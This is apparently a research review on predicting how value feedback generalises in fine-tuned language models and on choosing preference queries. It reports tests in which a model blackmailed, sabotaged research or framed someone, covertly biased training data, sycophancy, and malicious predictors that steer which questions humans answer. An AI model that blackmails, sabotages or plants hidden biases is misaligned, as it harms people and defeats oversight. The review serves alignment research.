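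*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared training on cases close to a test with training on the principles behind good behaviour. The test had three scenarios, in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. On average, it took the harmful action 22% of the time. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on replies that avoided the harmful action, but this reduced the rate only to 15%.

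Training on replies that also discussed the ethics of the situation worked much better. To produce these replies, the researchers instructed the model to value things like honesty and human oversight, then removed the instruction before training on its replies. They also tried an entirely different kind of case, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (short pieces of text) | Harmful actions |
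|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations were much less like the test, but they matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on them also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test. It almost never blackmailed anybody, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

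Most of the improvement came from the quality of the advice. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues used the same questions but left out this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

These results don't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the instructions and rewriting could also have changed what the replies recommended. In a more controlled comparison, Li and colleagues expanded five rules in two ways, to about the same total length. One version explained the values behind the rules, and the other added more detailed rules. Both reduced harmful behaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting a safety rule to justify causing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the original rules, 12% with the detailed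 rules and 2% with the explanations.

Comparisons can also have unintended effects. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracks the open model Olmo-3-7B through its training, using 43,960 questions that each involve a choice between two values. The model gave more weight to safety-related values after fine-tuning on demonstrations, then less after DPO on comparisons. The two stages used different data, so these opposite effects cannot be attributed to the form of the feedback alone.

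### Implications for choosing queries

None of these studies used an acquisition function to select queries, so any lessons for active learning are inferences. One is that a system should estimate how an answer would affect the particular model it is training, as Lin and colleagues' Gemma experiment also suggested. A question that settled an important value in last year's model may have no effect on this year's.

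A system should probably also choose what kind of answer to ask for. Suppose it asks whether a smiling figure without a brain deserves the same treatment as a person. If the judge only says "no", the model could conclude that brains matter, that natural bodies matter, or that this particular figure is an exception. If the judge adds that nobody is there to feel anything, the model has evidence about which explanation is right, and could apply that explanation to cases that don't involve figures.

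Reasons take longer to give than verdicts, so the system would have to weigh the information they add against the extra time. Suppose a verdict takes ten seconds and yields 0.02 bits of EPIG, while a verdict with a reason takes a minute and yields 0.30 bits. The verdict with a reason yields more per minute, 0.30 bits against 0.12. Such figures would be hard to estimate, because the formulas average over a list of possible answers, and nobody can list every reason a person might give. Standard reward models also learn only from which response was preferred, so the developer would need another way to train on the explanation. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the successful explanations were long, polished replies written by an AI, and a hurried sentence from a person might have much less effect.

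Kutasov and colleagues' results also suggest a danger in using EPIG with a narrow target distribution. Queries that closely resemble the target questions will often score well, but training on cases like those in a test can improve the model's results on that test without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Developers should therefore check the model on important cases that the system did not use to score its queries.

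The chosen queries can also teach a model something as a group that none of them teaches individually. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" An active learner that selects mostly moral dilemmas could similarly teach a model to treat ordinary requests as dilemmas. Some of its queries may need to have obvious right answers, even though an acquisition function would score them low.

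## Can the effect of an answer be predicted before training on it?

Researchers learned how feedback on cheese or car repairs generalises by training models on it and testing them afterwards. A system that chooses its own queries needs to know the result before training, for every question it might ask and every answer it might get. The calculation is simple to state but would take too much computation to run in full, so a practical system would have to estimate the result.

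### The full calculation

For each possible answer *y* to a query *x*, the system trains a copy of the model on that answer. It then puts a sample of later questions to each copy. *When, Where, How* writes EPIG in a form that suits this procedure:

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p_*(x_*)}\Big[H[\bar q(y_* \mid x_*)] - \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,H[q(y_* \mid x_*, x, y)]\Big]$$

The copy trained on answer *y* assigns probability *q* to a later judgement, and *q̄* is the average of *q* over the possible answers, weighted by the present model's probability for each answer.

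The formula compares the trained copies with one another. Suppose two answers are equally likely, and the present model is evenly split on a later question. If one answer would move it to 80% "yes" and the other to 20%, the query scores 0.28 bits on that question. If both answers would move it to 80%, the score is zero, because the result is the same whichever answer the person gives. The model would still have changed, as Gemini 3 Flash did when training on reasonable examples made it ask for clarification all the time. To catch such side effects, a developer would also have to compare each copy with the present model.

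Suppose the pool contains 1,000 queries with two possible answers each. To choose a single query, the system must train 2,000 copies, one for each answer. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on two of their datasets using a low-rank adapter. The runs took 1,708 and 2,519 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, 2,000 runs would take between 40 and 58 days. Testing each copy on 500 later questions would also require a million judgements. Choosing 100 queries one after another would take ten to fifteen years on the same processor.

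### Estimating the change from gradients

One step of training moves a model's parameters a small distance against the gradient of its loss. If the system trains on answer *y* with learning rate *η*, its loss on a later example therefore changes by approximately

$$\Delta \ell(x_*, y_*) \approx -\eta\,\nabla \ell(x_*, y_*) \cdot \nabla \ell(x, y)$$

A positive dot product means that training on the answer would make the later judgement *y*₍*₎ more likely. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a paper on language-tutoring models, uses this product to measure how each training example affects a set of validation examples.

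Nobody knows the right judgements on the later questions yet, so a system choosing queries has to ask how far an answer would move each judgement in either direction. For comparisons, this takes a little algebra. Let *s* be the difference in score between the two responses in the query, *s*₍*₎ the difference between two options in a later question, and *p* the probability that the person prefers the first response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, training on "the first is better" changes *s*₍*₎ by *η*(1 − *p*)∇*s* · ∇*s*₍*₎. Training on "the second is better" changes it by *ηp*∇*s* · ∇*s*₍*₎ in the opposite direction. The average size of the change is

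$$2\eta\,p(1-p)\,\big|\nabla s \cdot \nabla s_*\big|$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the model can't predict the answer. The dot product is large when the query and the later question depend on the same parameters. Lin and colleagues' gradient score is higher for queries that would move the model in a new direction, and this formula also measures whether that direction affects the later questions. The formula needs one gradient for each of the 1,000 queries and one for each of the 500 later questions, so 1,500 gradient calculations replace 2,000 training runs.

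The system should average the sizes of the changes over the later questions, because positive and negative changes could otherwise cancel out. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) deals with a similar issue by adding up each training example's effects separately for the mathematics problems that fine-tuning helped and those it harmed.

This calculation estimates how much training on an answer would change the model, which can differ from how much the model should learn from it. BALD and EPIG give the coin-toss query a score of zero, but this calculation scores it highly whenever its gradient overlaps with those of important later questions, because fine-tuning on the answer would still change the model.

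Influence functions refine the estimate by taking account of the data that the model has already learned from. As the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) recounts, Koh and Liang adapted this statistical technique to neural networks, and Grosse and colleagues later applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The user first picks a quantity *f*, such as the score difference on a later question. The influence of an answer is the rate at which *f* would change if the answer received slightly more weight in training:

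$$\mathcal{I}_f(x, y) = -\nabla f^\top\, C^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(x, y)$$

The matrix *C*, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values. Multiplying by its inverse makes the predicted movement smaller in directions that existing data constrain and larger in directions they don't. One more answer about politeness would therefore have little predicted effect after a thousand others, while an answer about a feature that never varied in the training data could have a large one.

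For a model with 14 billion parameters, *C* has about 2 × 10²⁰ entries, so researchers approximate it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses an approximation called EK-FAC. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses low-rank adapters, which leave far fewer trainable parameters.

The approximations can be wrong. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three of them by retraining small language models on controlled selections of data. The examples the methods marked as influential were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the grammatical feature or fact being tested, and the results varied between settings. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) adds that influence in a neural network describes how the network responds when an example is given more weight, which does not directly predict the result of retraining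 without that example.

Choosing a query also means comparing two different answers to the same question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* treats replacing an answer as a separate intervention from changing its weight. I would trust these scores to discard clearly irrelevant queries, but not to choose between the best two.

### Placing a hypothetical answer in the context

Some models learn from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. With such a model, the system can test a hypothetical answer by adding it to the input. *When, Where, How* (November 2026) does this using expected predictive information gain in context (EPIC), which is unrelated to the EPIC distance between rewards. EPIC was built for tabular foundation models, which predict a table's missing labels from its labelled rows.

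In each round, EPIC shortlists 64 unlabelled rows. About a third are the hardest for the model to classify, a third are similar to later cases for which its predictions are uncertain, and the rest are random. For every shortlisted row and every possible label, EPIC adds the row with that label to the table, uses the model to predict up to 256 later cases, and computes the score given above. A task with two labels needs 128 hypothetical tables and up to about 33,000 predictions per round. These models learn by having labelled rows added to the table, so the calculation is close to exact for the rows and cases it samples.

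The paper compared EPIC with other rules on twenty datasets, requesting up to 100 labels in batches of ten. With all 100 labels, EPIC beat random selection on 16 datasets. It typically needed 63% of the labels to match the accuracy that random selection reached with all of them. For the first 60 labels or so, however, a rule that chose uncertain rows of varied kinds did better than EPIC. The paper attributes this to the model being unable to make informative predictions about the later cases when it has very few labels. A new system could have the same trouble predicting how an answer would affect its values, at the stage when it has the most to learn.

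A much simpler rule did about as well as EPIC, with no statistically significant difference in accuracy. It took the later cases on which the model was least certain and asked for the label of the most similar available row. On the larger datasets, it took 18 seconds per run, compared with 145 for EPIC. If that held for values, a system could skip the hypothetical answers. But it would need a good measure of similarity, and judging which question about emails is most similar to a failed safety test is much harder than finding two similar rows in a table.

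A language model can also read a hypothetical answer in its prompt before it judges the later questions. With 1,000 queries, two possible answers to each and 500 later questions, that takes a million short responses and no training. This method would predict the effect of fine-tuning only if the model generalises in the same way from its prompt as from training. Liu's *may research note* gives some evidence that it does. In a pilot study for the work on value generalisation described below, instructing a model to follow one rule, such as not telling white lies, shifted its behaviour on eight other rules in a pattern that correlated significantly with the effects of fine-tuning. However, an instruction states the rule, whereas a model given a single judged case would have to infer it.

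Models also copy surface patterns from their prompts. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models several sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer was 8. A model that copied the pattern would answer 4. One version of OLMo3-32B got 81% of such questions right, a version from slightly later in pretraining got none, and a still later one got 82%. If a hypothetical answer to a moral question is "no", some models might say "no" more often to the questions that follow. A developer could check for this by rewording the query so that the same view requires a "yes".

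### Comparing the directions of values

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may also indicate which values will spread to which others. Liu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 against the grid of effects they had measured by training. They started with 211 rules that other researchers had extracted from Anthropic's constitution. They kept 66 values that a judge could recognise in a single reply and whose opposite a model could also demonstrate, such as giving honest feedback on creative work or leaving out padding.

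Public preference datasets contained enough examples of 49 of these values. For each one, Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a model with DPO on 4,000 comparisons and another on 5,000 demonstrations. They did this with four base models, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo-3 and the 8- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-3. They tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values supported different actions. This produced eight 49-by-66 matrices of effects, one for each combination of base model and training method.

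Training on a value closed an average of 26% to 42% of the remaining gap on that value, depending on which of the eight experiments it was. The side effects on other values could be large. In the DPO experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average effect was 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18 in absolute size on the others. The most harmful effect was −0.79, which means the model followed the affected value about a fifth as often as before.

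To predict these effects without the training, Liu and colleagues had the base model write replies that supported a value and replies that opposed it. They averaged the activations for each set at one layer of the model and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space, called a persona vector. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions for two values align, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. They predicted that training on one value would strengthen another more when their directions were more similar. They also tried predicting from the direction in which DPO would push the activations, the difference in weights between models trained for and against a value, and the similarity of written texts.

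They scored each method by the rank correlation between its predictions and the measured effects, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the true order. The best activation-based methods reached 0.45, while comparing written descriptions of the values reached 0.05. The highest possible score was 0.89, because cosine similarity predicts the same effect of honesty on kindness as of kindness on honesty, and the measured effects were not quite symmetrical.

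If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a predictor with a correlation of 0.45 picks the larger of two effects about 65% of the time. A predictor based on descriptions would be right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and one at the ceiling would be right 86% of the time. A developer who guessed from a constitution's wording which values go together would therefore learn almost nothing about how they interact in training.

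In a test with the two smaller models, Liu and colleagues replaced the model's own examples with the real DPO comparisons. Surprisingly, the persona vectors did not improve significantly, and the gradient directions became significantly worse. These methods seem to capture what a value has in common across many situations, whereas a query is about one situation.

The results of training a different model were a better guide. Matrices from different models correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 when both used DPO, and at 0.87 to 0.94 when both used demonstrations. A developer could therefore run the experiments on a small model and apply the results to a larger one. But the correlation between DPO and demonstrations was only 0.58 to 0.69, so the small model should receive the same type of feedback as the large one. The models in these comparisons learned from the same examples and faced the same test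 scenarios, which probably made them look more alike than two models with different training histories would.

### Simulating the effect of a dataset

Wang and colleagues used activations to predict which behaviours would change and by how much. They ran the training examples through the model before fine-tuning and recorded its activations at the last token of each example. They averaged these activations, multiplied the average by a strength *α*, and added the result to the model's activations while it answered test questions. They used these answers to predict what the model would say after fine-tuning.

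Their hardest tests used data with a hidden bias. People and language models had screened the text so that it appeared unrelated to a target such as pandas or Ronald Reagan, but fine-tuning on it could still change how often the model named that target as its favourite animal, leader or place. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o reading the data detected any risk. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

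| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

For Reagan, the method correctly predicted a rise, but of 13 percentage points when the real rise was 89. For New York City, it got both the direction and the size wrong. It overestimated the effect of training on harmless instructions, predicting an 11-point rise in the rate of unsafe replies when the real rise was 4. Because the method can both underestimate and overestimate, a single correction factor would not fix its errors.

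Even the good predictions are less impressive because of how the strength, *α*, was chosen. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a system scoring new queries would have to fix the strength before it knew the outcome. A strength of 3 or more could also turn the model's output into repetitive nonsense. The method took about 450 seconds per dataset on Qwen3-14B, so scoring 2,000 hypothetical answers at that rate would still take about ten days.

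### A line from one domain to another

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a simpler regularity in November 2026. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, then measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others, such as home repairs. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. For each pair of domains, the two rates approximately followed

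$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The function Φ⁻¹, the probit, converts percentages to a scale with no upper or lower limit, on which 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The relation is a straight line on this scale. For example, if *α* were −0.5 and *β* were 0.7, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 31% of the time. If it gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time, the rate for home repairs would be 58%.

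When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a line to all five models, it explained at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 pairs of domains in their main analysis. Prediction was weaker for models that were left out of the fit. To test this, the researchers fitted the line to four models, used it to predict the fifth, and repeated this for each model in turn. The median *R*², the share of variation explained, was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers. Typical errors were about 10 percentage points for both.

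In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe answers, the line did worse than guessing the held-out model's average rate. The worst case was OLMo-3-7B, trained on advice about extreme sports and tested on cooking, with an *R*² of −6.81. Its cooking rates hardly varied, so even an error of 14 points was large by comparison.

The slope also depends on which part of the model the developer trains. Updating only the last three layers made unsafe behaviour spread less than updating only the first three. The median difference outside the training domain was 28 points among matched runs in which the model gave unsafe answers within that domain at least half the time. Sycophancy spread almost completely with either set of layers. Predicting an answer's effect therefore requires knowing how the system will train on it as well as what the answer is.

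A system using the line would still have to train on each hypothetical answer or predict its effect within the domain by other means, because *p*₍in₎ is the rate after training. It would also need earlier training runs to fit the line. The line is most useful for extending a result measured on emails, which are easy to test, to medical reports, where tests may be harder.

The setting in which a person gives an answer can also affect how far it spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that behaviour spread less when models learned it under a system prompt far from their default persona than under one close to it. This held for four behaviours and two models. An answer about how the assistant itself should behave may therefore spread further than the same answer about a character it is playing. The paper uses this distance only as a guide to which context will make a behaviour spread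 less, and does not use it to estimate how far the behaviour will spread.

### From thousands of examples to one answer

A query adds a single answer, whereas Liu and colleagues trained on 4,000 or 5,000 examples of each value and Mukherjee and colleagues on at least 2,048. The Reagan dataset contained 8,747. Wang and colleagues made predictions from small samples of the Reagan data, but their method averages the examples, so it doesn't account for how many there are. At a strength of 2, it predicted the same 17.6% preference for Reagan from four examples as from 256. Wang and colleagues left the effect of individual examples to future work.

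One answer may have an effect too small to measure directly. If 4,000 answers contribute equally to moving a later judgement by 20 percentage points, each moves it by 0.005 points. Estimating that change from sampled yes-or-no replies, with a standard error no larger than the change itself, would take about 100 million replies. Reading the model's probabilities instead of sampling replies avoids the sampling error, but differences between training runs could still hide the effect.

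Wen and colleagues similarly found that training a partly pretrained OLMo3-32B for one more step on randomly chosen documents barely changed its probabilities on their tests, even at a very high learning rate. A well-chosen moral question should have more effect than random documents, and examples need not all contribute equally. As few as 200 benign examples suppressed emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, but that is little evidence of how much the first example contributed.

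Gradients avoid the measurement problem because they give the rate of change directly. But they describe only a very small step from the current model, so they can't show whether the fiftieth answer on a topic will suddenly change how the model interprets the first forty-nine.

The system also doesn't know what the answer will be. Researchers who train a model on 4,000 honest replies know which value they are teaching it, but a system that asks whether a false excuse is better than an awkward truth has to guess the answer. Suppose it is 90% sure that people prefer the truth. By the formula for comparisons, the expected answer would move its later judgements by 0.1 units and the surprising one by 0.9, so it predicts an average effect of 0.18. If people are evenly split, the average is 0.50, and the system has underestimated the effect by almost two-thirds.

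Correctly guessing an answer still doesn't show which value lies behind it, as with a bare "no" about the brainless figure. Comparing activation directions requires somebody to specify that value, but the purpose of the most useful queries is to find out what it is.

### Predicting the effect of a batch

A system could predict the effect of a batch of related queries, as a compromise between predicting the effect of one answer and that of thousands. Suppose a developer sorts the 1,000 queries into 20 themes of 50, such as conflicts between honesty and kindness. For each theme, the system trains two copies of the model, each as if people mostly favoured a different side. That takes 40 training runs instead of 2,000. At the speeds Wang and colleagues recorded, those runs would take between 19 and 28 hours on one processor.

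The effects would also be easier to detect. On the same assumption of equal contributions, 50 answers would move a later judgement by 0.25 points, and getting a standard error of that size would take 40,000 sampled replies instead of 100 million. The system could collect these by putting each of its 500 later questions to a copy 80 times. A clear result would need more replies, but still a manageable number.

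This method needs fewer training runs because it ignores most of the possible outcomes. Fifty yes-or-no questions have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns of answers, and the system would test only two of them. People might, for example, favour kindness in small matters and honesty in large ones, and neither copy would represent that pattern. The developer could add a few mixed patterns like this one, each requiring one more training run, or ask a few of the questions first and build the patterns around the answers.

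Grouping by theme can also easily waste questions on near-duplicates, as Clarke found with batches of clips. EPIC has the same weakness because it picks the ten highest-scoring rows in each round without checking them for overlap. Checking for overlap by retraining would be impractical, since even choosing the best two of 1,000 queries together would take about two million runs. A system could instead use gradients to reduce overlap among the 50 questions in a theme, and use training runs only to compare themes.

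Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that activations can predict how a model trained on a mixture of values will behave. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values, with 2,000 comparisons per value. They inserted a reply that violated the trained values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to those values afterwards. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors did so more reliably, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Similarity between written descriptions did not significantly predict this. Training on a batch of unrelated values may therefore instil each one less firmly, even if the batch covers a wider range.

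A smaller model could be used instead of the large one for the first comparison of themes, because Liu and colleagues' matrices agreed closely across models. The shortlisted themes would then need to be tested on the model that will be trained on the answers. Wen and colleagues took versions of one model from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned, while others became slightly safer. An estimate from another model, or from an earlier version of the same model, could therefore have the wrong sign.

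Each batch also tests the predictor. After the system has trained on people's answers, it can compare the change it forecast on later questions with the change that occurred. For example, the developer can scale down the forecasts for honesty if they have been three times too large, and stop using the forecasts for consent to choose questions if they have had the wrong sign.

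## Can a system find the cases where its values would go wrong?

Checking forecasts against results corrects a system only on the questions that somebody checks. Most of the methods so far choose questions based on the system's uncertainty, so they can miss errors it is confident about, which may be the worst ones. For example, a system that is confidently wrong about brains but uncertain about wind will request feedback on wind, unless something other than its uncertainty leads it to request feedback on brains.

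### Asking whenever two explanations disagree

One approach is to keep every hypothesis that fits the answers so far, however unlikely it seems, and ask a person whenever two of them disagree. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) develops this into a learning framework, usually called KWIK. Taylor explains it as a game in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is true. Cases then arrive one at a time, and the learner doesn't choose them. For each case, it either gives an answer or outputs "I don't know", in which case it sees a person's label. It wins if none of its answers is wrong by more than a small margin and it outputs "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

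If the list of hypotheses is finite and the labels contain no noise, the learner can always succeed. It answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. When they disagree, it asks for the label, which eliminates at least one of them, so it asks at most |*H*| − 1 questions, where |*H*| is the initial number of hypotheses. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 89 answers to predict every fight, whereas memorising the outcome for each possible group of patrons could take 1,024.

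Another of their examples shows how an ordinary learner can stay wrong forever. An agent can take one of three routes, and the cost of each stretch depends on three features with unknown weights. The agent tries the middle route, where two of the features always occur together. It then fits equal weights to all three, which predicts a cost of 13 for the middle route and 14 for each of the others, so it keeps taking the middle route and never discovers that the top one costs 12. A KWIK learner would check which costs its observations determine. They don't determine the cost of the top route, because one stretch of it has only one of the paired features, so the learner would try that route next.

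In the same way, a KWIK learner would ask about brains even if it were 99.9% sure of the answer, as long as one hypothesis on its list predicted a different answer. This caution can greatly increase the number of answers the learner needs. Suppose that an action is acceptable only if it has certain features out of a possible 40, and the learner has to find out which. A learner that is allowed to guess will make at most 41 mistakes, while one that must never be wrong could need on the order of a million answers. Noise increases the number further. Li and colleagues' formula requires 738 answers to estimate the share of people who would answer "yes" to a single question to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

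Taylor points out that KWIK learning works only for very simple sets of hypotheses, and that it assumes the truth is among them. Her own work tried to weaken this assumption to a "grain of truth":

$$Q(f) \geq \frac{1}{k}P(f) \quad \text{for every } f$$

*Q*(*f*) is the probability that the system initially gives to a value function *f*, *P*(*f*) is the probability it should have given, and *k* is a constant. If *k* is 1,000, the system can underrate the right value function by a factor of up to 1,000 but can't rule it out. Taylor's early results suggested that a system could perform well and avoid catastrophic behaviour under this assumption in at least some settings. The assumption fails if the right value function is missing from the hypothesis class, because the system then gives it a probability of zero.

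### Rivals that differ from the truth at one point

A learner that chooses its own cases sometimes needs far fewer answers. Taylor argues that if the learner can always find a question whose answer will eliminate half the remaining hypotheses, it needs only about log₂ |*H*| questions, or 20 for a million hypotheses. In her example, a system has four hypotheses: that cancer is good, that cancer is bad, that years of healthy life are good, and that years of healthy life are bad. A programmer says that removing a tumour is good, which leaves "cancer is bad" and "years of healthy life are good". The programmer then says that killing everyone is bad. Killing everyone would also end cancer, so this answer rules out "cancer is bad" and leaves only "years of healthy life are good".

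Taylor also gives a counterexample in which no question does much good. Take a hypothesis *h* that answers every question with 0 or 1, and for each possible case *x′* add a rival that differs from *h* only there:

$$h_{x'}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - h(x) & \text{if } x = x' \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If *h* is true, a question about any case eliminates only the one rival that differs from *h* in that case, so eliminating a million rivals takes a million questions. For an AI system, *h* could be the values its developers intended, and each rival could be the same values with an exception for one situation. A hypothesis class that contains every computer program includes rivals like these.

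Taylor suggested that a learner might favour *h* because it has a shorter description, but she did not know whether this would work. A preference for simplicity can also lead a learner to the wrong hypothesis, as it apparently did in the coin game, where going to the end of the level was a simpler goal than getting the coin.

Methods that limit the total number of errors don't control when the errors happen, so even a single error could fall on a very important decision. A single error would hardly matter in a system that makes many decisions, all of them small.

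### One human answer for 100,000 questions

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games, posed this difficulty as an open problem. A powerful predictor predicts how a person would answer 100,000 questions a day, and the person has time to answer only one of them. A day goes badly if any of the predictions is unacceptable. The problem is to choose the one question so that as few days as possible go badly.

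Christiano assumes that the predictor learns efficiently, meaning that over any sequence of answers, its total log loss is at most 10 bits higher than some good-enough predictor's. For example, a predictor that initially gave the good-enough one a probability of 1 in 1,024 would meet this bound, because log₂ 1,024 is 10. He also assumes that a day goes well if the predictor's expected loss, added up over all the questions, is less than 1 bit higher than the good-enough predictor's.

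On a bad day, the predictor has an excess loss of at least 1 bit on at least one of the 100,000 questions. If the person answers a randomly chosen question, the answer reveals at least 1/100,000 of a bit on average. At that rate, using up the 10-bit allowance could take a million bad days, or about 2,700 years.

Christiano doubted that any method could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. His worst case has about a thousand equally likely models, each making one peculiar prediction that the others don't. This resembles Taylor's counterexample because each answer may eliminate only one model. He would have been happy with any limit that did not grow with the number of questions.

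A predictor with an explicit set of hypotheses can meet that standard. Each day, the person can answer the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. If at least one in a thousand of the hypotheses is good enough, standard techniques then limit the number of bad days to about 1,000.

An opaque predictor outputs only its predictions, not the different parameter settings that BALD compares to separate noise in people's answers from uncertainty in the model. To choose a useful question, the system would need to estimate how much better the good-enough predictor would do on it, and Christiano saw no clear way to do this. The ensembles that researchers attach to language models do provide explicit hypotheses, but only a few, all built on a shared representation.

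The predictor could instead try to predict which questions it will answer badly. If it finds one, the person's answer teaches it a lot. If it picks a question it answers well and misses one it would have answered badly, it can still learn to search better, but perhaps exponentially more slowly. It is hard to decide what counts as a bad answer, because even the best possible predictor will sometimes mispredict what a person says. Without access to the hypotheses, it is hard to tell these unavoidable errors from ones the predictor could learn to avoid.

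Christiano wanted a solution that would work even if the predictor's errors were adversarial, but searching for disagreement can be dangerous in that case. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* considers a group of predictors of which one is good and the others may be malicious. A malicious predictor could deliberately disagree about a strange question so that the system asks a person to answer it, with harmful results. The proposed remedy is to ask only about questions that come up naturally, and only when predictors with good records disagree about them. A malicious predictor could then wait for a convenient question but not invent one. The system might have to stop and ask at a bad moment, so the proposal also allows a limited search for disagreements about questions that are likely to come up soon.

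### Errors inside a tree of questions

Christiano was especially interested in a harder version, in which the system answers a large question by breaking it into smaller ones. Suppose someone asks how many prime numbers have exactly 100 binary digits. The system can ask how many of them start with 10 and how many with 11, add the two answers, and split each of those questions again. There is one possible question for every string of up to 100 binary digits, so the tree contains about 2.5 × 10³⁰ questions.

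If the system would give an absurdly large answer for the primes that start with 100100, and correctly predicts this, the error passes up the tree and ruins the final total. Random checks would almost certainly miss it. This shows why Christiano wanted a limit on bad days that doesn't depend on the number of questions. A limit of 1,000 bad days would be as useful here as with 100,000 questions.

An AI system might judge a complicated plan in the same way, by judging its parts and combining the results. A mistaken value in one small part could then change the system's verdict on the whole plan, even if it would judge the plan correctly when asked directly. Christiano thought that if this version of the problem could not be solved, it would be a real challenge for his proposal to build capable systems out of such trees.

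### Consulting a mentor before acting

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that has to act while it is still learning, when some mistakes can't be undone. At each step *t*, the agent meets a situation *x*ₜ and either takes an action *y*ₜ or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The function *μ*ₜ gives the probability that an action avoids catastrophe at that step. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe over *T* steps is therefore

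$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The agent never observes these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. As *T* grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help should approach zero.

The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one:

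$$|\mu_t(x, \pi(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi(x'))| \leq L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here *π* is the mentor's policy, and *L* sets how quickly the advice becomes unreliable as the distance between the situations grows.

This is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's rate of asking falls to zero, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided. Their proof divides the situations into many small sections, and knowing the right action in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and *L* is 1. The agent learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of getting through all of them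 safely is about 1 in 77,000.

An agent can avoid this result if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. Rules that set a single threshold on a line have a VC dimension of 1. In the construction with many sections, the dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit. The theorem proving that the agent can succeed requires a finite VC dimension and situations that are not too concentrated in any small region. It also holds if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that allows an adversary to choose the situations.

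The algorithm that achieves this limits the number of mistakes by keeping a weight for each candidate policy, asking the mentor at random times, and lowering the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It limits the harm from each mistake by also asking whenever the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take.

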